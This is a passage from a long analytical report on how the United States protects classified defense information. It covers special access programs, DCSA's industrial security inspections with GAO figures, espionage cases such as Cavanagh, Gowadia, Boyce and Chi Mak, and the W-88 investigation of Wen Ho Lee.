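Northrop's plant at Pico Rivera, California, which was developing the B-2 stealth bomber, did better. In a June 1987 report, also titled *Information Security*, GAO auditors traced all 251 documents in a random sample. However, Northrop's own checks had left 780 items unaccounted for by the end of 1986, when the plant held about 260,000 documents that it had to track individually. Management strongly supported security, and training was thorough. The plant had also had a full-time Defense Investigative Service inspector since January 1986, which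 fits the explanation that inspection matters.

Nobody has shown that a foreign service obtained any of the missing documents. Northrop said it did not know whether anyone had compromised them. At DoD's request, both companies withheld the information GAO needed to judge how sensitive the documents were.

Starting in 1983, GAO urged DoD to let the Defense Investigative Service inspect SAP contracts. DoD at first objected, partly because inspections would give more people access to the programs. The current rules move further from GAO's advice. By July 2029, DoD organizations must stop using DCSA to inspect their SAP contractors and designate another security office. Losing DCSA's inspections may matter little, since GAO reported in April 2026 that DCSA conducts less than 40 percent of its required contractor inspections. But the organizations that manage the programs will choose their own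 inspectors, which resembles the arrangement that failed at Burbank.

### Thomas Cavanagh and the FBI sting

Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the Pico Rivera plant, was deep in debt when he tried to sell stealth secrets to the Soviet Union in late 1984. A foreign intelligence wiretap picked up one of his calls, according to Circuit Judge Kennedy's opinion in Cavanagh's appeal. The Los Angeles Times' *Engineer Pleads Guilty to Espionage* cited government sources who said the FBI had been monitoring the Soviet consulate in San Francisco and the embassy in Washington.

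Two Russian-speaking FBI agents then posed as Soviet spies and met him three times in December. At the second meeting, according to the FBI's *The Spy Who Struck Out* (2004), he handed over manuals and blueprints he had carried out of the plant under his coat. At the third he delivered more documents, received $25,000 and was arrested minutes later. He pleaded guilty in March 1985. The judge sentenced him to life in prison, more than the 99 years prosecutors had recommended, according to a press clipping in the CIA's archive.

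The documents left the plant despite its security, but counterintelligence stopped them from reaching Moscow by watching the buyer rather than the engineer.

Cavanagh still worked at Northrop, so better rules for departing employees would not have stopped him. His lawyer told the court that Cavanagh thought the government could simply have fired him. Firing him would have ended his access to the files, but he would still have been in debt and would still have remembered what he knew about the bomber.

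### Noshir Gowadia and knowledge that outlasts a clearance

Noshir Gowadia worked at Northrop from about 1968 to 1986 and helped develop the B-2's propulsion system and stealth features, according to the Department of Justice. He remained a contractor on classified work until his clearance ended in 1997, and then sold his expertise abroad.

In August 2010, after a 41-day trial, a federal jury convicted Gowadia on 14 of 17 counts, and he received a 32-year sentence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order Denying Motion to Vacate, Set Aside, or Correct a Sentence* (2015) describes the case. Gowadia helped China design an exhaust nozzle that would reduce a cruise missile's heat signature, making it harder for heat-seeking weapons to find. The indictment alleged that he was paid about $110,000 and sometimes entered China without getting his passport stamped. The jury also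 found that he had sent classified information to people in Switzerland, Israel and Germany, and had unlawfully kept defense secrets.

Investigators got an early lead when a customs X-ray of a shipping container that Gowadia had sent from Singapore to Honolulu showed an 18-inch stack of papers. The FBI found that the papers concerned the B-2 and technology for defeating heat-seeking missiles. Agents later copied the contents of his laptop at an airport and obtained his emails, two of which had an attachment containing special access material. Gowadia argued that some of the documents in the case were unclassified, but the court found ample grounds for searching his house even without them.

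One of the files he sent to his Chinese contact had the date March 20, 2005, in its name. His clearance had ended about eight years earlier, and he had left Northrop about 19 years earlier. A thorough check when he left each job might have recovered papers, but neither that check nor removal from an access list could erase what he had learned. The Taipei Times (2010) quoted a remark that the case had "litigated know-how." Only laws and the threat of prison could apply to that knowledge, and prosecutors could use the Arms Export Control Act, which bars people from exporting defense services without a license.

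### What the secrecy costs

The standard example of weak scrutiny is the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy's carriers. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won a fixed-price development contract in January 1988. In April 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress the program was on course. Within about two months, the contractors admitted the aircraft would be late and cost more than the contract's ceiling. Cheney canceled it in January 1991, after the Navy had paid about $2.7 billion and before an A-12 had flown.

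Special access had kept out many of the analysts who would normally have challenged the schedule and budget. But secrecy was only part of the problem. A Navy inquiry found that officials inside the program had seen warnings in the contractors' cost data and had not passed them on clearly. Giving more people access would have helped only if someone with access had been willing to report the problems.

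The A-12 also raised the issue of duplicated work. In the lawsuit over the cancellation, the contractors said the government had failed to share extensive knowledge of stealth from earlier secret programs. The government replied that litigating this claim would expose state secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled for neither side because the courts could not safely decide the claim, and the parties settled in 2014. The claim remains unproven. DoD now requires its oversight officials to ensure that SAPs do not duplicate one another.

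The access rules also leave programs with fewer skilled people to choose from. Even a useful engineer is unlikely to be nominated if nobody in the program knows them. Officials may admit people with interim clearances case by case, which suggests that waiting for full clearances can delay work.

In 1997 a commission on government secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, described secrecy as a form of regulation whose rules the public cannot see. It argued that the government would protect its important secrets better if it kept fewer secrets overall. It also called for a single set of security standards for special access programs, as another commission had in 1994. The Department of Defense now has a common rulebook, the *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025).

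Complaints about excessive secrecy continue. John Plumb, then DoD's top space policy official, said DoD had overclassified some information so heavily that it hampered its own work, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD completely rewrites classification policy for secret space programs* (2024). He said moving anything from a SAP to ordinary Top Secret would bring "massive value to the warfighter," as quoted in ExecutiveGov's *John Plumb on DOD's Classification Memo for Secret Space Programs*.

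Secrecy can leave an asset less protected. According to the Federation of American Scientists, GAO once found that DoD had excluded special access assets from its program for protecting critical infrastructure. Under the 2024 rules, officials are to evaluate these assets.

### Whether SAPs have the best record

The F-117 is the best evidence that SAPs work. DoD hid the aircraft's existence for more than seven years after its first flight, even though the program needed a factory, an airfield and a full unit of pilots and mechanics. No public prosecution has shown that a spy sold the design during those years. SAPs also keep access lists short, which should limit what any one insider can give away.

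Critics can reply that failures in these programs are also the hardest to see. The public learned that Lockheed was missing documents only because employees went to Congress. In December 2025, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General completed its *Evaluation of a Classified program FY 24-1*, but the report's public page gives little beyond the title, date and report number. Outsiders cannot tell whether the program was a SAP or whether it had lost anything.

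The reply is strong enough that nobody outside the government should claim SAPs have the best record. A fair test would compare all losses from SAPs with all losses from ordinary classified programs of similar size and equal interest to foreign spies. The stealth cases support the narrower conclusion that SAPs can delay disclosure, but their own controls may be poor at catching insiders. A wiretap exposed Cavanagh, and a customs X-ray helped expose Gowadia.

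The extra rules also protect only the information that officials place under them. Hackers later stole data on the F-35 fighter from contractors' less protected networks.

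## Clearing and inspecting private contractors

Most classified work at private companies takes place outside special access programs, under the ordinary rules of the National Industrial Security Program (NISP). President George H. W. Bush's Executive Order 12829 created the NISP in January 1993 to replace the separate industrial security programs that federal agencies had run. The detailed rules are in the program's operating manual, which DoD issued as a federal regulation in December 2020.

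DCSA runs the program for DoD and 35 other agencies. It oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and 5,500 classified computer systems, according to GAO.

### Getting a facility clearance

The current rule, in the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, requires a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor a company for a facility clearance. The company cannot apply for itself, and it must need access to classified information for a legitimate government purpose. Sponsorship can begin as early as the bidding stage if bidders need classified information to write their proposals.

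DCSA then examines the company itself. It must operate under American law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of integrity and lawful conduct in business. It must also name people to three posts:

- a senior management official, who is accountable for the facility and cannot delegate that accountability;
- a facility security officer, who directs the daily protection of classified information;
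- an insider threat official, who runs a program to spot employees who might steal or leak secrets.

All three need personal clearances at the same level as the facility's clearance. One employee may hold more than one of the posts. This makes sense at a firm with only a few staff, but it can leave security to someone with little time for it. One DCSA employee told GAO about an owner, also the firm's security officer, who said, "I don't have time for this. I'm an engineer."

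DCSA also looks at majority owners and anyone else who can influence the company's management or its classified work. It can require these people to get clearances, or let the board formally exclude them. To exclude someone, the board declares that the person will not have access to classified information and cannot harm the company's performance of classified contracts.

A company with a facility clearance still needs DCSA to approve its safes, rooms and procedures before it can store classified material. Many companies never seek that approval, because their employees read classified material only at government sites or at other contractors' plants.

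The clearance lasts until DCSA ends it, so the government depends on later reports and inspections to learn that a company has changed.

### Limiting foreign owners

A foreign owner could try to get secrets by giving orders rather than recruiting a spy. DCSA therefore considers whether a foreign interest has the power to direct a company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. This includes power it has never used, and power that comes from shares, contracts or influence over board appointments.

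The government wants foreign investment in the defense industry where that is compatible with security, so it lets foreign-owned companies sign agreements that limit the owner's influence rather than automatically barring them. The strictest kinds are the voting trust and the proxy agreement, under which cleared American citizens exercise the foreign owner's voting rights. A special security agreement lets the owner be represented on the board but adds cleared outside directors. DCSA must consider further measures before a company with a special security agreement can see the most sensitive categories of information.

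Each company under foreign influence must also form a government security committee. The committee makes sure that the company has policies to protect classified and export-controlled information and promptly investigates and reports violations.

These arrangements depend on DCSA knowing who owns the company. Companies must report changes in ownership, but industry representatives told GAO that DCSA can take a year to approve an update. The reporting system accepts only one change at a time. GAO did not measure how often the agreements kept secrets from foreign owners.

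### Computers, reports and self-inspections

A company that wants to process classified information on its own computers must appoint someone to manage their security and document the controls on each system. DCSA specialists review these documents before authorizing the system and help inspect it afterward.

Contractors must also report security violations, suspicious contacts, and information that might affect an employee's clearance. These reports can help counterintelligence staff see what foreign intelligence services want. In 2023, nearly two-thirds of the suspicious contacts that contractors reported came from two regions, the Near East and East Asia and the Pacific.

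Under the eCFR's *Procedures*, each contractor must inspect itself at least once a year. Its senior management official then certifies in writing that the inspection took place and that the company has corrected any problems. The contractor's insider threat program must gather relevant information from across the company, including personnel, security and cybersecurity records. In principle, this lets someone notice that an employee with money troubles has also been copying unusual files.

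In half of GAO's 12 focus groups with DCSA field staff, participants said that many contractors' insider threat programs were ineffective. One participant recalled asking a five-person company about its program and hearing, "Well, we look at each other and that's it." Participants in six groups said that poor self-inspections were usually a sign of security problems, and some described companies filling in the forms without really checking.

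### What inspectors can do

DCSA usually announces its inspections, which it calls security reviews, but it can conduct them without notice. Inspectors may question employees and examine any area or container under the company's control. One inspector can review a small facility with no classified material in a day, while a large plant may need a team that includes computer specialists.

DoD's guidance sets a baseline of one review every 12 months for facilities that hold classified material or have foreign ownership agreements, and one every 18 months for the rest. DCSA may adjust the interval based on risk. It rates each facility superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory, and is supposed to return within 30 days of an unsatisfactory rating.

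The main penalties restrict the company's business. If DCSA invalidates a facility clearance, the company cannot bid on or win new classified contracts until it fixes the problem, though it can continue existing work if the customer agency agrees. If DCSA revokes the clearance, the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. People who deliberately mishandle secrets can also go to prison.

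### GAO's April 2026 review

GAO's figures show how far inspections have recovered since the pandemic, when DCSA largely replaced them with remote monitoring.

| Fiscal year | Reviews completed | Industrial security staff | Of these, in the field | Spending (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49 | 400 | 319 | $109.4 |
| 2022 | 2,775 | 412 | 310 | $103.7 |
| 2023 | 3,618 | 394 | 294 | $102.8 |
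| 2024 | 4,692 | 403 | 293 | $139.0 |
| 2025 | 4,634 | 479 | 329 | $163.2 |

DCSA conducted 4,634 reviews in 2025, but not all of the 12,500 cleared facilities were due for one that year. The last year for which GAO gives both the number due and the number reviewed is 2023, when 9,611 facilities were due and DCSA reviewed 3,618, or about 38 percent. This is in line with GAO's overall figure of less than 40 percent. If about as many facilities were due in 2025, DCSA reviewed nearly half of them, which is an improvement but would still leave thousands of reviews overdue.

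The shortage dates back to at least 2018, when GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* reported that officials at DCSA's predecessor could not manage their workloads. In 2023, DCSA told its superiors that it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry. Its preferred option would have added 436 inspectors, computer specialists and managers over several years. By September 2025, the under secretary of defense's office for intelligence and security had adopted none of DCSA's options, saying the proposal lacked supporting data and had little connection to policy requirements.

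DCSA's staff grew by 76 in fiscal year 2025, but more than half of the new staff went to headquarters, partly to handle a new duty of vetting companies for foreign influence. The field staff was only about 3 percent larger than in 2021. DCSA spends $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year on vetting people, roughly eight times what it spent on industrial security in 2025. Its officials say they have little discretion to move that money.

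In 2019, DCSA set up a central office to oversee lower-risk facilities remotely and save inspectors' time. The office now covers about 5,000 facilities that hold no classified material, and in June 2025 it had 11 government employees and 47 contractors. All 12 focus groups criticized it. One participant said of the facilities returned to field oversight that "every one of them is a mess." The participants were field staff, who have an interest in showing that remote oversight can't replace them. However, DCSA's own analysis also suggests that security worsens when facilities are neglected. Its officials said they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year that a review is late.

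Inspectors and contractors documented 815 violations that were open at some point in fiscal year 2025. GAO gives this breakdown:

| Type of violation | Share |
|---|---|
| Data spill | 58.9% |
| Improper storage | 11.5% |
| Access breach or unauthorized disclosure | 6.5% |
| Physical loss | 6.3% |
| Improper physical transfer | 5.6% |
| Other or undecided | 11.2% |

A data spill occurs when classified information appears on an unclassified system, such as when someone pastes a secret figure into an ordinary email. Spills are typically accidents, but GAO's categories do not record intent. By September 2025, DCSA had closed 576 of the violations, after an average of about 67 days. The other 239 had been open for an average of about 101 days.

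The two-month figure measures how long DCSA and the company took to investigate and close the case, so it does not show how long the spilled secrets stayed on a network that hackers could reach. A company might delete the file within an hour and still spend weeks on the paperwork.

GAO made four recommendations: give regional staff better tools for analyzing risk, adopt a plan to deal with the staff shortage, assess the remote oversight office, and consult users while building a replacement for DCSA's slow industrial security database. DoD agreed with all four in a letter dated April 1, 2026. It promised, among other things, to study whether to change how often inspectors visit and to propose a plan by the end of December.

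In August DoD gave GAO more detailed plans. DoD had already reassigned some DCSA staff to industrial security, and it aimed to finish its plan for addressing the shortage by the end of September 2027. GAO still lists all four recommendations as open.

DoD's plan to lengthen the interval between reviews could make the inspection figures misleading, because DCSA would complete a larger share of the required inspections without visiting more companies. The change could still be sensible if inspectors then spend their time at the facilities with the most valuable secrets.

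### Four insiders at defense contractors

Four well-known prosecutions in California give some idea of whether clearances and inspections catch spies, though all four began before 2016, when DoD started requiring contractors to have insider threat programs.

Christopher Boyce was 21 when TRW, a contractor in Redondo Beach, hired him as a clerk in 1974. He received a clearance and worked in a vault used for secret communications about CIA satellites. From 1975 his friend Andrew Daulton Lee sold documents and code material from the vault to Soviet officers in Mexico City. Mexican police arrested Lee outside the Soviet embassy in January 1977 and found film of documents about Pyramider, a satellite system that the CIA had considered but never built. Lee's arrest led the FBI to Boyce, who had already left TRW. Both men were convicted that year.

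Boyce told a Senate subcommittee in 1985 that his background investigators had not interviewed any of his friends, and that employees drank alcohol in the vault. As a convicted spy, he had reason to blame his employer, but a more thorough investigation or an unannounced inspection could have found these problems.

James Harper, a Silicon Valley engineer, did not need a clearance to get classified research on missile defense and on protecting Minuteman nuclear missiles from attack. His girlfriend and later wife, Ruby Schuler, was a secretary at Systems Control, a contractor in Palo Alto, and gave him access to it. Between 1979 and 1981 he sold documents to Polish intelligence for about $250,000.

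Harper approached the CIA anonymously through a lawyer in 1981, hoping for immunity. A CIA source inside Polish intelligence helped the FBI identify him, and agents arrested him in October 1983, a few months after Schuler died. He pleaded guilty and received a life sentence.

Chi Mak, an engineer with a Secret clearance, worked on quiet electric drives for Navy ships at Power Paragon in Anaheim. The FBI began investigating him in 2004. Agents watched his home and searched his trash, where they found torn-up lists of military technologies to collect. In October 2005 they arrested his brother, who was about to fly to China with an encrypted disk of technical documents.

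At Mak's 2007 trial, a Navy investigator testified that Mak had admitted passing information to China since about 1983. The defense disputed this. The jury convicted him of conspiring to break export laws and of acting as an unregistered Chinese agent, and the judge sentenced him to more than 24 years in prison. The public record is much clearer about how agents built the case than about what first led them to Mak.

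The Mak investigation also exposed Dongfan "Greg" Chung, who had worked on the space shuttle at Rockwell and then Boeing. Agents searching Mak's home found a 1987 letter to Chung from a Chinese aviation official. In September 2006 they searched Chung's house and found about 300,000 pages of company documents, including trade secrets about a shuttle antenna and the Delta IV rocket. Chinese officials had been sending him requests since 1979, so he may have been active for about 27 years. A judge convicted him of economic espionage in 2009 and sentenced him to more than 15 years in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *United States v. Chung* (2011).

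As far as the public record shows, no background check, inspection or report from a co-worker exposed any of the four. The breakthroughs in their cases came from a foreign police force, a source in a foreign intelligence service and FBI investigations. The cases of the stealth engineers Thomas Cavanagh and Noshir Gowadia were similar.

The NISP may still stop some insiders whose cases never reach court. A company that notices an employee taking documents home may fire the person or report them to DCSA, and investigators may deny a clearance to someone who would otherwise have become a spy.

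The Mak and Chung cases are also weaker tests of the NISP than they seem. Both men had clearances, so vetting failed to stop them. But the material at the center of their trials was unclassified, so the NISP's rules for storing and tracking secrets did not apply to it. Only the Boyce and Harper cases show those rules failing to protect classified documents, and both thefts happened more than 40 years ago.

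### Clear rules and a strong incentive

The best argument for the NISP is that it gives companies a financial reason to take security seriously. A contractor that depends on classified work can lose future income if DCSA invalidates its clearance, so even an executive who cares little about espionage has reason to pay for safes and a competent security officer.

The NISP's rules are also specific. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that this lack of ambiguity made the requirements easier to understand and comply with. Detailed rules also help inspectors, who can check whether a company has done a particular thing instead of debating whether its security is good enough. Other interviewees found prescriptive standards too rigid, and one expert warned that companies can treat them as a checklist and assume that completing it makes them secure.

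Contractors themselves report most of the violations that DCSA records, even though a violation could count against them. This is some evidence that companies cooperate, though some probably hide their mistakes to avoid a harsh penalty.

The threat of losing a clearance works best when companies expect DCSA to find serious failures and act on them. GAO does not report how many clearances DCSA invalidated or revoked, so its review does not show how often DCSA carries out the threat. A company that has gone three years without an inspection may reasonably doubt that DCSA would revoke or invalidate its clearance.

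## The W-88 warhead investigation and Wen Ho Lee

The W-88 investigation began with signs that China had secret information but no indication of who had supplied it, whereas most of the contractor cases began with a lead on a particular person. The W-88 is a small thermonuclear warhead designed at Los Alamos for the Trident II submarine missile, and in the 1990s it was the newest warhead in the US arsenal.

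China obtained some information about the W-88 warhead, but investigators have never publicly established the source. Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, copied weapons files without authorization, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage or produced evidence that he gave the files to China. Officials and reporters often failed to separate what China had obtained, where it came from, and what Lee had done.

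### The walk-in document

China tested smaller thermonuclear warheads between 1992 and 1996, and some American scientists suspected that it had used US secrets. In 1995 a walk-in, someone who approaches an intelligence service uninvited, gave the CIA a classified Chinese document. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *Assessments*, the document described technical characteristics of seven US warheads, some in more detail than others.

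The House's Cox Committee, which investigated technology transfers to China, disclosed that Chinese intelligence had directed the walk-in, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. Nobody has explained convincingly why China would have handed over the information. It may have wanted to make its arsenal look more formidable or to set off a disruptive spy hunt, or it may have blundered.

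Notra Trulock, the Energy Department's intelligence chief, assembled a panel of bomb designers and intelligence analysts to study the evidence. The panel's work became a central subject of the Justice Department's *The Bellows Report* (2000), a review of the whole case led by federal prosecutor Randy Bellows. According to its chapter *The Predicate*, the panel concluded in two carefully worded pages in September 1995 that China had obtained some classified information, which had helped it avoid unproductive approaches, but that it might have made its advances on its own.

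The FBI never received those two pages. Trulock's office instead briefed the bureau on a much larger loss, and no weapons designer attended. Bellows concluded that the FBI had therefore spent years investigating "the wrong crime."

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001), written under Senator Arlen Specter, explains why the size of the loss mattered. If China had obtained the whole W-88 design, investigators would look for one person in one place, whereas scattered facts about several warheads could have come from many people over many years.

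### Gwo-Bao Min and Peter Lee

Two earlier cases had made the weapons laboratories seem the obvious place to search. In the first, the FBI suspected a Livermore scientist of giving China data in the late 1970s or early 1980s on the neutron bomb, a warhead that kills mainly by radiation. The scientist lost his job, but prosecutors lacked the evidence to charge him. Press reports in 2000 named him as Gwo-Bao Min.

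Peter Lee, who was not connected to the W-88 case, had worked on lasers that simulate thermonuclear explosions. In a December 1997 plea bargain, he admitted describing this classified work to Chinese nuclear scientists in 1985 and failing to disclose lectures he gave in China in 1997 on using radar to track submarines. He received a year in a halfway house. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage, partly because the Energy Department had declassified the laser information in 1993 and the Navy did not want to discuss the radar in court.

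The Min case also brought Wen Ho Lee to the FBI's attention. Lee was born in Taiwan in 1939, became a US citizen in 1974 and joined Los Alamos in 1978. In December 1982 an FBI wiretap recorded him phoning Min, the Livermore suspect, and offering to find out who had "squealed" on him. Lee falsely told agents he had never tried to contact Min. He later said he had thought Min was in trouble for helping Taiwan, which Lee had also done by sending it unclassified but export-controlled documents.

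Energy Department security staff recommended ending Lee's access to secrets, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The FBI instead used him to help investigate the Livermore scientist, gave him a polygraph test that it considered satisfactory, and closed his case in March 1984.

### From seventy names to one couple

In September 1995 the Energy Department began an administrative inquiry into the W-88 loss, staffed by one of its own investigators and an FBI agent on loan. The FBI could have taken over but chose to wait for the result. It also set aside its own inquiry into Lee, which it had opened after a senior Chinese weapons scientist visiting Los Alamos in 1994 greeted him as someone who had helped China. Lee had never reported knowing the scientist.

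*The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, by Bellows's team, reconstructs the department's investigation. The department's investigators interviewed only three people and spent about four weeks on records at Los Alamos and Livermore. They did not seek out the panel's weapons experts, partly because they feared alerting a suspect. One interviewee told them that many people had access to the warhead's development, but no known draft of their report includes that remark.

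Investigators listed 70 Los Alamos employees who had traveled to China, then made a shorter list of those who also had access to W-88 data. They ruled out Livermore after a scientist there misunderstood a question about dates. They never visited Pantex, the plant that assembles warheads, or reviewed employee records at Sandia, which had turned the W-88 design into a usable weapon.

The FBI agent knew the work was unfinished and wrote a plan for investigating the other sites. The department's intelligence office deleted his plan before sending the report to the FBI on May 28, 1996. The office also dropped a third suspect without explanation and described Lee and his wife, Sylvia, who had also worked at Los Alamos, as "the most logical suspects." The agent's name stayed on the report, though he had not seen the final version.

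Two days later the FBI opened a full investigation of the Lees alone. In December 1998 a newly arrived FBI supervisor in Albuquerque read the report, called it "a piece of junk" and thought there could easily be 300 suspects.

Bellows thought Lee was a reasonable suspect because he had access to secrets, had made two trips to China and had a history of suspicious contacts. The mistake was to make Lee and his wife the only suspects.

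Investigators have disagreed about whom to blame for this. Bellows held both agencies responsible but thought the Energy Department had misled the FBI. Specter put more blame on the FBI for not doing its own work, because the Chinese document alone was reason enough for a broad investigation. These views are compatible, since a bad report would have done less harm if the FBI had checked it.

### What China obtained

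The public learned of the case in early 1999, and within a year four groups had published assessments of what China had gained. The Congressional Research Service summarized all four.

| Assessment | What China obtained | Other sources of China's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence community, April 1999 | Basic design information on several modern reentry vehicles, including the Trident II's, and various weapon design concepts | Open publications and China's own work |
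| Cox Committee, May 1999 | Classified information on seven warheads, including every type then deployed on US ballistic missiles | Unclassified publications and contacts with US scientists |
| Rudman panel, June 1999 | Agreed on balance with the intelligence community | Agreed on balance with the intelligence community |
| Stanford critique, December 1999 | Found the Cox Committee's theft allegations largely unsupported | Saw no way to separate public knowledge, Chinese design work and stolen information |

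A reentry vehicle is the part of a missile that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. Former Senator Warren Rudman led the Rudman panel, a group from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that later recommended reorganizing how the government runs the weapons laboratories.

The three official groups agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, but disagreed about how much it had gained. The Cox Committee reported that stolen information had given China designs "on a par with our own." The intelligence community was not sure that China had any documents or blueprints. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board rejected both the view that China had learned very little and the view that it had nearly duplicated the W-88.

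The Stanford physicist W. K. H. Panofsky argued that the Cox Committee had either greatly overstated the effect of the losses or failed to state it at all. Nicholas Rostow, who had worked for the committee, replied that almost all its important findings rested on classified evidence. If so, outsiders cannot check the committee's boldest claims. The intelligence community's version is easier to accept because an independent panel reviewed it and the Rudman panel then endorsed it, although both panels also relied on secret evidence.

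China denied stealing anything and said it had developed the neutron bomb and smaller warheads itself. The walk-in document shows only that China had some of the information, not whether espionage sped up that work.

### Where the information came from

According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, W-88 data had been available since at least 1983 to many organizations, including the Energy Department, the Defense Department and private contractors. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said a detailed description of the warhead had gone to 548 recipients.

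The FBI could have learned this as early as September 1996, when a scientist at Energy Department headquarters told agents that the Navy and contractors would have had the plans too. The agents recorded the interview, but neither the FBI's Albuquerque office nor its headquarters followed up.

Bellows's team said a much wider search was finally under way in 2000. By then the FBI reportedly had evidence that errors in the Chinese document matched information held by an organization that helped assemble the weapon, possibly Sandia, Lockheed Martin or the Navy. In October 2000 reporters learned that the search had shifted toward DoD and its contractors. Officials had been slow to translate 13,000 pages of Chinese documents that suggested China had taken more missile secrets than warhead secrets.

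No public prosecution has identified the source. The Rudman panel concluded, in findings reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, that most of the evidence about losses at the laboratories supported "plausible inferences" but not "irrefutable proof." Senator Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and had no doubt that espionage had occurred, said in 2001 that nobody yet knew how or from whom China got the information.

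Wide distribution of the information made the theft easier to commit and hard to trace. The Chinese document contained technical data that hundreds of people could have supplied, whereas the Venona cables had included details that pointed to Klaus Fuchs.

### What Lee did with the files

Lee worked in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs thermonuclear weapons. He worked on computer codes that simulate explosions. In 1993 and 1994 he gathered 19 collections of files on the laboratory's classified network and moved them to an unclassified system accessible from the internet. He then copied 17 of them onto nine portable tapes. In 1997 he copied more files, including current design codes, directly onto a tenth tape. The Senate Judiciary Committee put the total at more than 800 megabytes, equivalent to over 400,000 pages.

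The laboratory's system for spotting unusual computer use flagged Lee's transfers in 1993, but it flagged about 180 users a week, and nobody investigated him or told counterintelligence staff. Some officials later said that no unauthorized person seemed to have opened the files on the unclassified system. But Lee's daughter testified that she had logged in to Los Alamos computers from her university to play a game, so the system was open to more people than it should have been.

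Lee said the tapes were backups, in case the laboratory changed its operating system again or the computers crashed. He acknowledged that leaving the files on the open system and making the tapes had broken security rules. He also said he had thrown the tapes away. FBI agents searched a landfill in late 2000 but reportedly could not find them.

The two sides disagreed about the files' value. Stephen Younger, a senior weapons official at Los Alamos, testified in December 1999 that in the wrong hands they could "change the global strategic balance." John Richter, a veteran weapons expert, testified in August 2000 that 99 percent of the information was publicly available and that the most valuable material was data from more than 1,000 nuclear tests. When Lee copied the files, they were categorized as "Protect As Restricted Data," which the laboratory used for large and changing sets of scientific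 data. The government raised their classification only after he was fired. This weakens the claim that he knowingly took the country's most valuable secrets, though he had still put protected weapons data where it did not belong.

### Fifty-nine counts and a guilty plea to one

Los Alamos fired Lee on March 8, 1999. On December 10 a federal grand jury indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling weapons information. Some of the charges carried a possible life sentence because they alleged that he had meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. When the judge ordered prosecutors to say which nation, they listed eight governments, including those of Australia and Switzerland. Lee had allegedly been interested in working in seven of the eight places.

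Lee spent the next nine months in jail without bail, in solitary confinement and often in shackles. The case for holding him weakened in August 2000, when Richter testified and FBI agent Robert Messemer admitted giving inaccurate testimony about Lee's honesty. Judge James Parker decided to release him on bail, but an appeals court blocked the release.

On September 13, 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defense information and agreed to answer questions about the tapes. Prosecutors dropped the other 58 counts. Judge Parker sentenced Lee to the 278 days he had already served. Parker told Lee that he had been "terribly wronged by being held in custody pretrial" and apologized, blaming senior executive branch officials for misleading the court.

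Attorney General Janet Reno said the plea gave the government its best chance of learning what had happened to the tapes. Specter thought Lee's actions had been dangerous but doubted the government's reasons for jailing him under such harsh conditions. Officials had known about the files since March 1999 and had not tried to monitor Lee's communications in the nine months before his arrest. Specter asked whether officials had imposed the jail conditions to force a confession.

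Critics also compared Lee's case with that of John Deutch, a former CIA director who had kept highly classified files on home computers connected to the internet. The Justice Department at first declined to prosecute Deutch. President Clinton pardoned him in January 2001, the day after he reportedly signed an agreement to plead guilty to a misdemeanor. People who defended treating the two men differently pointed to their alleged intentions, but prosecutors never presented direct evidence that Lee had intended to harm the country.

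### Missed chances to stop the copying

The FBI was investigating Lee for part of the time he was copying files. Bellows's team, the Attorney General's Review Team, thought the FBI could have searched his computer at any time from 1994 to 1998. The team's *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments* explains why the FBI did not.

For much of the investigation, the FBI's Albuquerque office ranked Lee's case last in its foreign intelligence program, which was itself one of the office's lowest priorities. FBI headquarters sent two more agents to help, but Albuquerque gave them other work. Lee had signed a waiver in April 1995 allowing the laboratory to monitor his computer use, but a counterintelligence official missed it in the laboratory's records, and the FBI believed it needed a court order to search his office computer. Agents finally searched the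 office in March 1999, with Lee's written consent.

In 1997 the FBI sought to wiretap Lee under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires approval from a special court, but Justice Department lawyers refused to send the request to the court. Reno defended them, partly because the FBI had not eliminated other people with the same access. Bellows and Specter both thought the lawyers were wrong. But Bellows also found that the request repeated the Energy Department's false account of the loss, so nobody could properly have submitted it once the truth was known. Reno's objection about other suspects was sound, because the failure to examine them was one of the inquiry's worst flaws.

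The most serious failure was leaving Lee's access unchanged. At first the FBI wanted him to keep his job so that he would not suspect an investigation. In August 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told the Energy Department that it should no longer let the case affect its decision about his access. The department did nothing until December 1998. In the meantime Lee could enter a vault holding about 50,000 classified documents and use X Division's classified computers. Keeping a suspect in place can make sense if agents are watching him, but the FBI did not have Lee under surveillance.

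Contract examiners reported that Lee had passed a polygraph test in December 1998, and the FBI nearly ended its investigation. Polygraph specialists at the FBI and the Energy Department later rejected that reading. On March 7, 1999, FBI agents told Lee that he had failed, and they made threatening references to electrocution, but he did not confess.

Investigators were looking for someone who had leaked the W-88 design when they discovered that Lee had mishandled other files, about six years after he began copying them.

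### Ethnic profiling and its effect on staff

Vrooman said in August 1999 that Lee's ethnicity had been "a major factor" in making him a suspect. Two others involved in the investigation, Charles Washington and Michael Soukup, agreed. Vrooman said 15 people who had done nuclear weapons research and visited China were missing from the shorter list of suspects. A news report described one white scientist who was not on the list, though he shared Lee's specialty, worked on classified information and had gone to China on a professional trip. According to *Report confirms US government misconduct in Wen Ho Lee spy case* (Martin, 2001), the Energy Department's 1995 plan called for looking first at US citizens of Chinese heritage.

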